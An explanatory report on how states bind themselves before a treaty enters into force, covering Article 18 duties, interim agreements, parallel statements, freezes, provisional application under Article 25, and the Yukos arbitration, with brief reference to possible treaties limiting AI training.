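# Provisional application and interim agreements before treaty ratification, and their use for limits on AI

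## Why signed treaties wait, and what can bind states in the meantime

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. A state that signs a modern treaty usually only endorses the text. The duty to carry it out begins when the treaty enters into force, after enough governments have won approval at home. That can take a few months or several decades, and sometimes it never happens.

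States have several ways to make limits operate before a treaty takes effect. They can apply the treaty provisionally, conclude a smaller temporary agreement while they negotiate the full one, each declare that they will respect a limit as long as the other side does, or agree to go no further than they already have. Much of the experience with these methods comes from arms control. A treaty limiting how companies and governments train AI models would face the same delay, because it would have to go through the same procedures, and the models would keep changing in the meantime.

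### From signature to entry into force

Most of the rules for making treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which opened for signature on 23 May 1969 but did not enter into force until 27 January 1980. The United States has never ratified it, but American judges and administrations usually treat much of it as customary international law, as Mulligan explains in *International Law and Agreements* (2023), a guide written for the US Congress. Customary law consists of rules that bind states because states generally follow them out of a sense of legal obligation.

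States negotiate a treaty's text and adopt it, either unanimously or, at a large conference, by a two-thirds vote. Their representatives then sign it. In some agreements, the parties agree that signature alone will bind them. For weightier matters, governments sign "subject to ratification", which means that each puts the text through its national procedure, typically a vote in the legislature.

Ratification is a separate act that follows that vote. The state formally declares its consent to the other parties, either by exchanging documents with them or by filing one with a depositary, the official or government that keeps the treaty's records. The treaty enters into force as its text provides, on a set date or when a condition is met. If the text has no such provision, the treaty enters into force once every negotiating state has consented. A few procedural clauses, such as those on how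 to ratify and when the treaty takes effect, apply from the day the states adopt the text, because they govern steps taken before the treaty is in force.

New START, the 2010 treaty in which the United States and Russia capped their long-range nuclear weapons, went through these steps fairly smoothly. Formal talks opened in Rome on 24 April 2009, according to the U.S. Department of Defense, and Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed the treaty in Prague on 8 April 2010. The Senate held more than 20 hearings before consenting on 22 December 2010, by 71 votes to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018). Both houses of the Russian parliament approved the treaty in late January 2011. Obama signed the American instrument of ratification on 2 February, as VOA reported, and the treaty entered into force on 5 February, when the two foreign ministers exchanged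 instruments in Munich.

So approval took about ten months, nearly as long as the negotiation. The older START treaty had expired on 5 December 2009, and nothing replaced its inspections and counting rules for fourteen months. A looser 2002 agreement, the Moscow Treaty, remained in force, but it had no counting rules, and the parties did not have to report their warhead numbers under it until the end of 2012. When New START took effect in 2011, each side had seven years to come down to its caps.

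The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. The US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), 187 states had signed and 178 had ratified by December 2025, which would be more than enough for almost any other treaty. But nine of the 44 required ratifications were still missing in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy and research group, lists the nine states as China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran, Egypt, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to "mirror" the American position.

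Much of the difference comes from the entry-into-force clause. New START needed two ratifications, while the test ban needs 44, so any one of the hold-outs can keep it from taking effect for everyone else.

### How the United States takes on a commitment

US domestic rules on treaties matter here because they are unusually demanding and because the United States took part in most of the arms control agreements that supply the evidence on interim arrangements. In international law, "treaty" covers any binding agreement between states, but in American usage it normally means only an agreement that goes through the Senate. The president negotiates and signs the treaty, the Senate consents by a two-thirds vote, and the president, not the Senate, then ratifies it. The Senate can attach conditions, which the president must accept or else decline to ratify. When all hundred senators vote, 34 can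 block a treaty.

Mulligan cites an estimate that more than 90 percent of American international agreements are executive agreements, which bind the country internationally without the Senate's two-thirds consent. Some rest on an earlier treaty that the Senate approved, but the two types that matter most here rest on other authority.

In the first, Congress approves the agreement by statute or joint resolution, either in advance or after negotiations end. This formally requires only simple majorities in both houses and the president's signature, although the Senate's debate rules often mean that 60 votes are needed there. The United States used this route for the North American Free Trade Agreement and for the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missiles for five years.

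In the second, the president acts alone, using powers that the Constitution gives directly to the office. The result is called a sole executive agreement, such as the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. The president's legal authority is strong where the Constitution clearly assigns the subject to the presidency, as with the recognition of foreign governments. It is much weaker where authority over the subject is disputed and Congress objects, and the Supreme Court has not settled how it would judge such a case.

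Whether the United States should make arms limits as treaties or as executive agreements is contested. Presidents have traditionally sent arms control agreements to the Senate as treaties. When the Senate consented to several of them, including the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it declared that it would consider militarily significant limits on American forces only as treaties. A 1961 law on arms control also restricts what the president can do without Congress. But the State Department's checklist for choosing between a treaty and an executive agreement includes the agreement's proposed duration and the need to conclude it quickly. Both seem to favour an executive agreement for a short interim measure, though the checklist does not assign weights to its factors.

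Governments can also make political commitments, which are promises they do not intend to be legally binding. The standard example is the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 nations made pledges on borders, human rights and security. U.S. presidents claim the authority to make such commitments without Congress, which has long disputed the extent of that authority. Since September 2023, the State Department has had to report significant ones to Congress every month. Congress exempted those made under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, and some scholars think this lets many go unnoticed.

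A president can make sole executive agreements and political commitments without Congress, and any president can end them the same way. The Obama administration made the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a political commitment, and during the debate over it at least one legal scholar pointed out that a new president could drop it on the first day in office. President Trump left it in 2018. When Congress approves an agreement by statute, it can write the terms of exit into the law. If it does not, it is less clear whether the president can leave alone. The Justice Department concluded in 2018 that the president could leave the North American trade agreement without asking Congress, but some observers disagreed, and no court ever had to decide.

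### What signature alone obliges a state to do

A signature does carry one legal duty. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has ratified has the same duty before the treaty enters into force, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed". Rydberg (2024), in *Deciphering Interim Obligations under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention*, treats this duty as customary law, so it also applies to the United States, which has not ratified the convention.

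What a state must avoid before ratifying depends mostly on the word "defeat", which the drafters never defined, though they left a few examples. Hersch Lauterpacht, who worked on the text for the UN's International Law Commission, imagined a state that signs a treaty handing territory to a neighbour and then, before ratifying, disposes of all the public property that would have passed with the land. In 1935 a group of Harvard scholars had given a military example, in which a state promises not to fortify a place on its frontier and builds the forts while ratification is pending. In both examples, the state deprives the other side of what it bargained for before the treaty is ratified.

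A treaty that sets a numerical cap is harder to defeat before ratification. Suppose that two states sign a treaty allowing each of them 1,000 missiles, and one of them builds up from 900 to 1,200 before ratifying. It can still dismantle 200 missiles later and the treaty will work as intended, so it would be difficult to say that the buildup defeated the treaty's object and purpose. Rydberg states explicitly that Article 18 does not oblige a state to comply with the substantive provisions of a pending treaty, and here the main substantive provision is the cap itself.

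Some lawyers read the duty more broadly. One argument was that signatories of the Chemical Weapons Convention already had to observe most of its basic prohibitions, including those on developing and using the weapons. This seems more persuasive for a complete ban, where a single violation might defeat the treaty's purpose, than for a cap, which a state can exceed and later return to.

Enforcement is the other weakness. Courts and tribunals have occasionally considered Article 18, but according to Rydberg none has ever found a state in violation of it. Rydberg nevertheless concludes that the United States breached it after signing the statute of the International Criminal Court, by seeking agreements with other countries not to surrender Americans to that court. *The Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention* (Gragl and Fitzmaurice, 2019) criticizes the provision for leaving open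 both the conditions of a breach and its legal consequences. A government that tested the limits of Article 18 would therefore run little legal risk, though it might harm its diplomatic relations.

A state that has signed a treaty can also announce that it won't join. In 2002 the United States wrote to the UN Secretary-General that it did not intend to join the International Criminal Court's statute and so had no obligations from its signature. It sent a similar letter about the Arms Trade Treaty in 2019. Lawyers call this "unsigning", and it needs no notice period. If a state has not unsigned, Article 18 may be the only legal restraint that remains. Russia is in this situation with the test ban treaty, because it withdrew its ratification in 2023 but left its signature in place.

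### Four kinds of interim arrangement

States that want more than Article 18 requires have to agree on it. The devices they use fall roughly into four groups, all called "interim arrangements" here.

Under provisional application, states agree to perform all or part of the treaty itself before it enters into force. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention governs it. A state that breaks a provisionally applied clause normally incurs international responsibility, as it would under a treaty in force. Mulligan cites a maritime boundary agreement between the United States and Cuba that went to the Senate in the late 1970s. The Senate has never approved it, and the executive branch has kept it going through a series of two-year executive agreements.

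SALT I is the model for an interim agreement, which is a complete agreement with its own text and end date that applies while the parties negotiate a fuller one.

In parallel statements, each state declares that it will keep to a limit as long as the other does. In September 2025, President Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States "acts in a similar spirit" (Liang 2025, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal American reply. A few days later, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia was keeping to the limits, but only while the United States did (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The United States had still not made a matching statement.

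A freeze is a commitment to keep an activity or stockpile at its current level, usually to allow time for talks. In November 2013 Iran agreed with six powers to halt or hold steady much of its nuclear programme for six months, in return for limited sanctions relief, while they negotiated the agreement they reached in 2015.

| Device | Legally binding? | Who must approve it | How a state leaves | Example |
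|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional application | Yes, for the clauses that the states agree to apply | The negotiating states; national law decides whether a government can agree without its legislature | By notifying the others that it will not join the treaty, unless they agreed on another rule | US–Cuba maritime boundary |
| Interim agreement | Yes | The same bodies as for any binding agreement; in the US, the Senate, Congress or the president alone, depending on the subject | Under its withdrawal clause, or by letting it expire | SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 |
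| Parallel statements | Normally no | The head of government | By saying so, or by exceeding the limit | Russia's offer on New START's central limits, 2025–26 |
| Negotiated freeze | Usually no | The head of government, plus the legislature if a promised concession needs a law | By resuming the activity | Iran and six powers, 2013 |

These categories overlap because provisional application, interim agreements and parallel statements are legal forms, while a "freeze" is a kind of promise, which the parties can make in any form. SALT I, for example, was largely a freeze on missile launchers, written into a binding agreement.

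Legal force is also a weaker guide to durability than one might expect. By default, a state can end provisional application by notifying its partners that it will not join the treaty, which is quicker than withdrawing from many ratified treaties. A government that dislikes one provisionally applied limit must therefore renounce the whole treaty to escape it, unless the negotiators have agreed on a less drastic way out. By contrast, a government can let a parallel statement lapse without giving up anything else.

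The main objection to all four devices is that they let governments act before their legislatures have finished, or without them. According to Rydberg, Juan Manuel Gómez-Robledo, who studied provisional application for the International Law Commission, warned that states should not use it to evade their normal constitutional procedures. The warning has some force, since the treaties most in need of an interim device are often the ones that legislators are most likely to reject. If the United States had applied the test ban provisionally from 1996, its obligations would have begun three years before the Senate voted on the treaty in 1999.

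## Provisional application under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention

Article 25 has two short paragraphs. Under the first, states apply a treaty or part of it "provisionally pending its entry into force" if the treaty provides for this or if the negotiating states "have in some other manner so agreed". Under the second, a state ends its own provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party, unless the states have agreed on a different rule. The drafters did not define provisional application, specify when it starts or state what follows if a state breaches an obligation it is applying provisionally.

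The fullest account of the missing rules is the International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021), which contains twelve guidelines, each with a commentary. The Commission is the UN body of legal experts that drafted the Vienna Convention, and it returned to this subject in 2012. The Guide is not binding. It generally describes existing law, though the Commission admits that some of it is closer to recommendation. In its resolution *Provisional application of treaties* (9 December 2021), the UN General Assembly welcomed the end of the Commission's work but only "took note" of the Guide. The United States had complained beforehand that too little state practice supported some of the guidelines, so a government that disliked one of them would have room to dispute it.

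Most uses of provisional application are bilateral and routine. *Provisional Application of Treaties* (Mik 2022) cites UN figures of 1,783 treaties registered between 1946 and 2015 that allowed for provisional application, and 1,349 cases of actual use. By another estimate, states provisionally apply about 3 percent of the treaties registered each year. A prominent recent case is the trade and cooperation agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom, which the two sides signed on 30 December 2020 and began applying two days later, when the old trading rules lapsed. They had to extend the provisional period once, to the end of April 2021.

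### How states agree to apply a treaty early

Provisional application is usually based on a clause in the treaty. The clause can oblige every signatory to apply the treaty before it enters into force, or leave the choice to each state. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, a state opts in by making a declaration, while the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement on energy trade and investment, allowed signatories to opt out.

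When the treaty has no such clause, the states can still agree to provisional application "in some other manner". The first form listed in guideline 4 is a separate treaty, which can have any title, so an exchange of letters or a protocol will do. For example, the United Kingdom and the European Atomic Energy Community used an exchange of letters to start applying their nuclear cooperation agreement.

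States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally through a resolution of an international organisation or conference. The United States objected strongly to this part of the guideline, arguing that a resolution can create obligations only for states that consented to it. The Commission's wording requires the resolution to reflect the agreement of the states concerned, so the two positions are closer than the tone of the objection suggests. But a resolution adopted without a vote may not show which states agreed, or to what.

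The third form is a declaration by one state, accepted by the others. The International Law Commission treats this form as exceptional and requires express acceptance, so a failure to object is not enough. The Commission's own example does not meet that standard. When Syria declared in 2013 that it would apply the Chemical Weapons Convention provisionally, the other parties only refrained from objecting.

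The Guide also covers more states than Article 25. Article 25 refers to "negotiating" states, but the Commission dropped the word because states that did not negotiate a treaty sometimes apply it provisionally too. Montenegro, for example, became independent in 2006, too late to negotiate Protocol 14 to the European Convention on Human Rights, but it had the option of applying parts of that protocol early. This flexibility is useful for a treaty that hopes to attract states that join late.

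If a treaty is not yet in force, neither is its clause on provisional application, so it is hard to see how that clause can bind anyone. Mik concludes that the obligation always comes from a second, ancillary agreement, which the states conclude alongside the main treaty even when the only written trace of it is a clause in the main text. On this view, the ancillary agreement takes effect at once, before the main treaty enters into force. The Italian jurist Roberto Ago had given much the same answer in the Commission in 1965.

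### The start date and the choice of clauses

Under guideline 5, provisional application begins at the time set in the treaty or the separate agreement. States most often choose the day of signature, but they have also used a fixed calendar date, the day on which a government sends a notification, and the date of a decision by an international organisation. There is no fallback rule for when states don't specify a start, a gap that Mik criticises, and governments disagree about when provisional application would then begin. Finland and the other Nordic countries, for instance, think it can begin as soon as negotiators adopt the text, before anyone has signed it.

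States can provisionally apply only part of a treaty. The Commission noted as early as 1966 that they often do this to meet an immediate need or to prepare for the rest of the treaty. States frequently apply trade provisions this way. The European Union also uses partial application for agreements that it concludes jointly with its member states, because the Union has authority over some of the subjects and the member states over others.

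Rules of conduct are easier to apply provisionally than provisions that create institutions. States may hesitate to set up a court or a permanent agency under a treaty that may never enter into force, and whose membership changes whenever a state drops out. Preparatory commissions, which get an organisation ready to open, avoid this difficulty. Governments have sometimes provisionally applied parts of a treaty that create institutions. When the European Union and Switzerland agreed to link their markets in greenhouse gas permits, they provisionally applied the articles on coordination and on a joint committee, but withheld the committee's power to settle disputes.

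### From provisional "entry into force" to provisional "application"

The UN Secretariat's memorandum *Provisional Application of Treaties* (2013) traces the drafting of Article 25 from 1950 onwards. The Commission's two main drafters on the subject, the British lawyers Gerald Fitzmaurice and Humphrey Waldock, wrote of the "provisional entry into force" of treaties because governments generally used that phrase. Article 25 now uses "provisional application" instead.

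In 1965 Paul Reuter, a French member of the Commission, objected to calling the practice provisional entry into force. He argued that entry into force brings a whole treaty into effect, including its final clauses, whereas governments that used the practice wanted only to apply the substantive rules at once. Several colleagues agreed, but Waldock thought the difference was a matter of doctrine, and the Commission kept the old phrase in its 1966 draft.

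Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia reopened the question at the Vienna Conference in 1968 by proposing to replace "entry into force" with "application". The Czechoslovak delegate argued that a treaty could hardly enter into force twice. Waldock, now attending as the conference's expert consultant, replied that some instrument must be in force before anyone can apply its provisions. The delegates adopted the change by 72 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

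A year later, delegates argued about whether they had weakened the obligation. Article 26 of the convention (*pacta sunt servanda*) requires states to perform "every treaty in force" in good faith. India contended that a provisionally applied treaty was no longer "in force" and that only a general duty of good faith remained. The United Kingdom and Norway disagreed. Yugoslavia then proposed an extra article under which provisionally applied treaties would be binding. The drafting committee left the article out because it considered the point self-evident, and the conference adopted the provision that became Article 25 by 87 votes to 1, with 13 abstentions. The omission therefore doesn't suggest that the committee doubted such treaties were binding, although it left later governments room to dispute the question.

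### What a provisionally applied clause requires

Guideline 6 answers India's objection as far as a non-binding text can. Under it, provisional application produces "a legally binding obligation" to apply the treaty, or the chosen part of it, and the states must perform it in good faith. This is only the default, and states can agree that their early application will have no legal force, as the Netherlands pointed out in the 1960s, but they have to make that clear. In 2007, the arbitrators in *Kardassopoulos v. Georgia*, an investment case under the Energy Charter Treaty, rejected Georgia's argument that its provisional application had been merely aspirational.

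Under guideline 8, a state that breaks a provisionally applied obligation incurs international responsibility. Under the general law of responsibility, it must stop the violation and make good the injury it has caused. It cannot use its own national law as an excuse (guideline 10), although states may agree in advance to apply a treaty provisionally only as far as their national law allows, as in the clause at issue in the Yukos arbitration against Russia.

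Even so, the International Law Commission maintains that provisional application is not the same as entry into force. According to its commentary, provisional application "is not subject to all rules of the law of treaties", but the commentary does not list the rules that do not apply. Mik criticizes this omission with some justification. The one difference everyone accepts is that a state can leave more easily during provisional application. In its comments on the draft, the United States called this the "one seminal respect" in which the two situations differ.

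The main question the Commission deliberately left open, in Guideline 7, is whether and how a state can attach a reservation to provisional application. A reservation is a unilateral statement by which a state excludes or modifies the effect of certain treaty provisions for itself. The commentary does not rule this out in principle, but there was too little practice to support a rule. The United States wanted the guideline deleted as academic speculation. Mik sees no formal obstacle to such reservations and would apply the convention's ordinary rules to them by analogy.

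The uncertainty affects multilateral treaties most. In a bilateral treaty, one side's attempt to change the terms after signature is a request to renegotiate, not a reservation. In a treaty with fifty signatories, one state might accept a limit at once but try to exempt itself from reporting until it ratifies, and no settled rule determines whether the others must allow this. Negotiators can avoid the problem by specifying in writing which clauses apply early and whether a state may opt out of any of them.

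### How provisional application ends

Provisional application usually ends because the treaty enters into force. In a multilateral treaty this happens state by state, so some states may be full parties while others still apply the text provisionally.

The other main way to end provisional application is notice under Article 25(2). In 1962 Waldock proposed to the Commission that if full entry into force was "unreasonably delayed", any state could give notice and stop applying the treaty six months later. His colleagues found the test of unreasonable delay vague, and he withdrew the idea. The Commission's 1966 draft contained no exit rule, and governments added one at Vienna. Belgium had pointed out that without one, a state might need all the other states' permission to stop applying a treaty it had never ratified.

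Iran thought the result undermined the duty to keep agreements, and Greece warned that it could create insecurity, because a government in a parliamentary system might later change its mind. Poland made a late proposal for a six-month delay before an exit took effect, and Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) and India suggested limiting how long the provisional period could last, but none of these proposals was adopted. The period can therefore be very long. Mik gives the example of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947, which governments applied provisionally for more than four decades.

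A treaty in force is much harder to leave than one applied provisionally. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a state cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. The Commission decided not to add this notice period to guideline 9 because it wanted to preserve the flexibility of Article 25 and found too little practice to go on. It noted that provisional application of some treaties, such as those that set up institutions, calls for sufficient advance notice. Otherwise, a state's provisional application can end as soon as the other states receive its notification.

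States can agree to make ending provisional application harder or easier than it is under Article 25. In one agreement that the Commission reprints, a party's notice takes effect on the first day of the following month. Under the 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks that straddle national waters, a state can end provisional application by giving notice, without renouncing the treaty itself.

If the treaty has no such clause, it is less clear whether a state that still intends to ratify can stop applying it early. Article 25(2) mentions only a state that does not intend to become a party. Guideline 9(3) allows a state to invoke "other grounds" if it notifies the other states and specifies the grounds. According to the commentary, a state may want to end provisional application of a multilateral treaty while still planning to join, or to suspend its performance only towards a state that has committed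 a serious breach. This is sensible, but the Commission calls the possibility only "implicit" in Article 25, and a partner that wanted to keep the limit in place could contest it.

Mik adds that once a state has ratified a treaty, it can no longer end provisional application by announcing that it does not intend to become a party, while a partner that has not ratified still can. This limit may be weaker in practice, since Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban treaty before that treaty entered into force, but it still gives a government a reason not to ratify first.

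Under guideline 9(4), ending provisional application does not affect rights, obligations or legal situations that arose while it lasted. The Energy Charter Treaty goes much further. A signatory that stops applying it provisionally must normally keep protecting investments made during provisional application for another 20 years. A numerical limit on weapons or activities stops applying when provisional application ends, unless the negotiators include a provision that extends it.

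### An example with dates

Suppose two invented states, Arden and Belmar, sign a treaty on 1 March 2030. It caps each side at 500 missile launchers, requires each to send the other data every quarter, and sets up inspections. The treaty will enter into force when both have ratified it. Until then, one clause requires them to apply the cap and the data exchange provisionally from 1 April. The treaty has no rule on ending provisional application or on withdrawal.

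| Date in 2030 | Event | What Arden owes | What Belmar owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Both states sign | Only the Article 18 duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose | The same |
| 1 April | Provisional application begins | No more than 500 launchers, and quarterly data | The same |
| 10 June | Arden deploys its 540th launcher | The same as before, plus a duty to remove the excess and make good any injury | The same as before, unless it suspends performance in response |
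| 15 September | Arden's parliament rejects the treaty, and Arden sends notice that it will not become a party | Still the cap and the data | The same as on 10 June |
| 17 September | Belmar receives the notice | No cap and no new data, but responsibility for the earlier breach | No cap and no new data |

Arden and Belmar left inspections out of the part of the treaty they apply provisionally, so neither state is ever obliged to let the other inspect. Belmar therefore has to find the extra launchers by its own means or from Arden's data.

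After 10 June, Belmar can protest and keep to the cap, or it can stop complying in response to the breach. Exceeding the cap is very probably a "material breach", which the convention defines to include violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If the treaty were in force, Article 65 would require Belmar to notify Arden that it intended to suspend the treaty, and ordinarily to wait three months for objections. That procedure does not generally apply to provisional application, so Belmar could act much faster, although it would still have to notify Arden and give its reason.

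Under Article 78, a notification counts only when the other state receives it, so Arden's notice of 15 September takes effect on 17 September. Both states are free to build from that date. If the treaty had a depositary, the notice would legally reach Belmar only once the depositary had passed it on. If the treaty had been in force, Arden would first have had to show that it had a right to withdraw, and could not have left before 17 September 2031.

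Belmar keeps its claim for the fourteen weeks in which Arden exceeded the cap, but it would probably get little more than an acknowledgement of the breach. Arden no longer has to stay below 500 launchers, so it can leave the extra ones in place, and Belmar would struggle to prove a financial loss. Arden arguably still has to send any report that was overdue at the exit.

### Provisional application and national approval

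The International Law Commission states that provisional application is neither a substitute for entry into force nor "a means of bypassing domestic procedures". It also says that its Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties does not create any presumption in favour of using it. The General Assembly has stressed that provisional application is voluntary and optional.

Judging from the UN Secretariat's record, the drafters of Article 25 were less strict about this. In 1965 Antonio de Luna, a Spanish member of the Commission, praised provisional application as an elegant way to overcome the difficulties constitutional requirements create for ratification. Waldock had observed in 1962 that governments sometimes used it merely because they did not expect parliamentary approval in time. Some treaties applied this way achieved their purpose and ended without ever entering into force.

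At Vienna, Guatemala, Costa Rica, Cameroon and Uruguay said they could not support the article because it conflicted with their constitutions. Waldock was surprised by their anxiety, since no state has to agree to provisional application. His point answers a government worried about being forced into it, but does not help a parliament whose own government is eager to go ahead.

Waldock described two typical situations for provisional application, one where the matter is urgent and one where the treaty is plainly desirable and almost certain to win approval. The second raises less difficulty, because early application only anticipates what the legislature will do anyway. Provisional application would achieve most when a treaty is urgent but its approval is doubtful, and the Commission's warning also applies most strongly in that case. International law does little to enforce the warning, because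 under guideline 11 a state's consent stands even if it violated national rules on who may give it, unless the violation was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance.

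## National law on applying a treaty early

A government can agree to apply a treaty provisionally even if its own constitution gives it no power to do so. Under international law, that government bears most of the consequences. Guidelines 10 to 12 of the Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties contain the main rules. In the best-known dispute on the subject, over the Russian oil company Yukos, arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion under a treaty it had signed but never ratified.

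### When national law matters to other states

Guideline 10, which follows Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, bars a state from using its own law to excuse a breach. The International Law Commission applies this to all national law, whether or not it concerns treaties. For example, a government might provisionally accept a cap on missile launchers, and its constitutional court might then decide that only parliament could have accepted it. The government may have to stop observing the cap, but it remains responsible to its partner for any breach. It would do better to end provisional application by giving notice.

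A government might instead argue that it never validly consented. Guideline 11 allows this argument only if the consent violated a fundamentally important rule of the state's own law and the violation was manifest, meaning objectively evident to any state following normal practice and acting in good faith.

This is hard to prove. Nigeria made a similar argument before the International Court of Justice over a 1975 declaration on its maritime boundary with Cameroon. Nigeria's head of state had signed the declaration, but the military council then governing the country had not approved it. In 2002 the court accepted that rules on who may sign treaties are fundamentally important, but held that a limit on a head of state's powers is not manifest unless the state has at least publicized it properly. It also held that states have no general duty to follow each other's constitutional developments.

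Some countries have made their limits on provisional application harder to overlook. Brazil's constitution generally requires parliamentary approval of binding treaties, so Brazil ratified the Vienna Convention with a reservation to Article 25, which allows provisional application. A partner that accepted a Brazilian minister's promise to apply a treaty provisionally would struggle to claim that it could not have known of this limit. The American limits are less obvious to an outsider, because foreign ministries know that the Senate votes on treaties but also that presidents conclude most international agreements without such a vote.

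Under guideline 12, states can agree from the start that their national law will limit provisional application. A state that relies on such a clause is complying with the agreement, so guideline 10 does not prohibit this. The clause does not need a separate agreement, but it must be sufficiently clear.

Limitation clauses take two main forms. Some allow provisional application to start only after national procedures are complete. The European Union and the United Kingdom, for example, could apply their 2020 trade agreement from 1 January 2021 only after notifying each other that they had completed their internal procedures for early application. Other clauses start provisional application at signature but exempt whatever conflicts with national law. Under the first form, each state knows on the starting date whether its partner is bound, while under the second this may remain unclear until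 there is a dispute, as happened with the Energy Charter Treaty.

### The Energy Charter Treaty and Yukos

The Energy Charter Treaty was meant to encourage investment in energy by protecting foreign investors. Article 26 allows an investor to take a government to international arbitration. Under Article 45(1), each signatory agrees to apply the treaty provisionally so far as this is "not inconsistent with its constitution, laws or regulations". Article 45(2) lets a state refuse more simply, by declaring when it signs that it cannot accept provisional application, although its own investors then lose the benefits too. Russia signed on 17 December 1994 without making this declaration.

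Yukos was state-owned until Russia privatized it in the mid-1990s. Companies controlled by Mikhail Khodorkovsky and several associates won the auctions, and the shares later passed to three holding companies in Cyprus and the Isle of Man, which together owned about 61 percent of Yukos. Russian authorities arrested Khodorkovsky, a critic of President Putin, in October 2003. They then issued Yukos tax demands of more than $24 billion and auctioned its main production company, which the state oil company Rosneft soon acquired. Yukos was bankrupt by August 2006.

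The three holding companies had already begun arbitration under Article 26, claiming that Russia had expropriated their investment. The arbitrators agreed, finding that Russia had used tax measures to bankrupt Yukos in order to remove Khodorkovsky as a potential political opponent and acquire the company's assets. They reduced the damages by 25 percent because Yukos had committed some tax fraud, and awarded a little over $50 billion. Since Russia had not ratified the treaty, the arbitrators' authority to hear the case depended on provisional application.

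The arbitration had taken place in The Hague, so Russia asked the Dutch courts to set the awards aside. *Hulley v Russia* (2026), an English High Court judgment on enforcing the awards, gives the chronology.

| Date | Decision-maker | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2009 | Arbitrators | They have authority to hear the claims |
| 18 July 2014 | Arbitrators | Russia must pay the three companies about $50 billion |
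| 20 April 2016 | District Court of The Hague | Sets the awards aside because Russia had not validly agreed to arbitration |
| 18 February 2020 | Hague Court of Appeal | Reinstates the awards |
| 5 November 2021 | Dutch Supreme Court | Rejects Russia's arguments on the treaty, but sends its allegation of fraud in the arbitration to another court |
| 20 February 2024 | Amsterdam Court of Appeal | Rejects the fraud allegation |
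| 17 October 2025 | Dutch Supreme Court | Dismisses Russia's last appeal |

The main legal question was what had to be inconsistent with Russian law before Russia could rely on the limitation clause. Russia wanted to compare each article of the treaty with its law. The arbitrators held that the clause concerned only whether Russian law accepted provisional application in general. They thought Russia's approach would undermine the duty to keep agreements by letting national law determine the content of an international obligation. They found that Russian law did accept provisional application, so the whole treaty applied, and added that Article 26 was also consistent with Russian law on foreign investment.

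Voon and Mitchell (2018) report in *Ending International Investment Agreements* that the District Court denied that comparing individual articles with national law would undermine the duty to keep agreements. The court also noted that Article 45 mentions "regulations", and found it inconceivable that a state would ban provisional application as a whole in a mere regulation. The court seems to have had the better argument about the duty to keep agreements. States are free to make an obligation depend on their national law, as guideline 12 later confirmed, and a state that uses an agreed exemption is not breaking its promise.

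The District Court's next step was more doubtful. It held that Article 26 could apply only if Russian law provided a legal basis for this kind of arbitration. In its view there was none, because only Russian courts could decide disputes over expropriation by the state. It added that a treaty departing from Russian statutes needed parliament's approval, not just a minister's signature.

The Hague Court of Appeal read the clause differently again, asking whether Russian law excluded particular provisions, or types of provision, from provisional application. It found no rule that excluded arbitration. It then applied Russia's own reading and reached the same result, because Russian investment laws of 1991 and 1999 expressly allowed international arbitration.

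The three readings would give different results for a hypothetical country whose law permits provisional application, except for treaty provisions on tax, and does not mention investment arbitration. On the arbitrators' reading, the country must apply the whole treaty, including its tax provisions. On the Court of Appeal's reading, it must apply everything except the tax provisions. On the District Court's reading, it can also refuse arbitration, because its law provides no basis for arbitration.

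The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021) rejected the requirement of a basis in national law. It reasoned that "not inconsistent" means only that there is no conflict, so no matching national rule is needed. Otherwise investors would gain early protection only where national law already provided it, and provisional application would have no practical significance. The court thought that the Court of Appeal's reading was probably correct but not beyond doubt. If the outcome had depended on that reading, the Supreme Court might have had to consult the European Union's Court of Justice. Because Russia also lost on its own reading, the court left the point open, and the exact scope of the clause remained unsettled after four rulings.

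Russia's domestic safeguards did not help it either. A 1995 Russian law sets a six-month limit for sending a provisionally applied treaty to parliament. The government submitted the Energy Charter Treaty only in August 1996, but the Court of Appeal held that this did not affect provisional application. The government's statement in the papers it sent to parliament that the treaty's rules on provisional application conformed to Russian law also counted against Russia.

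The later rulings dealt with Russia's allegations that the shareholders had made false statements, withheld documents and secretly paid a witness during the arbitration, not with provisional application. The Amsterdam court found that Russia had raised the allegations too late and that they failed anyway. The Supreme Court dismissed Russia's appeal in 2025 and, as AP (2025) reported, called this "a definitive end" to the Dutch litigation.

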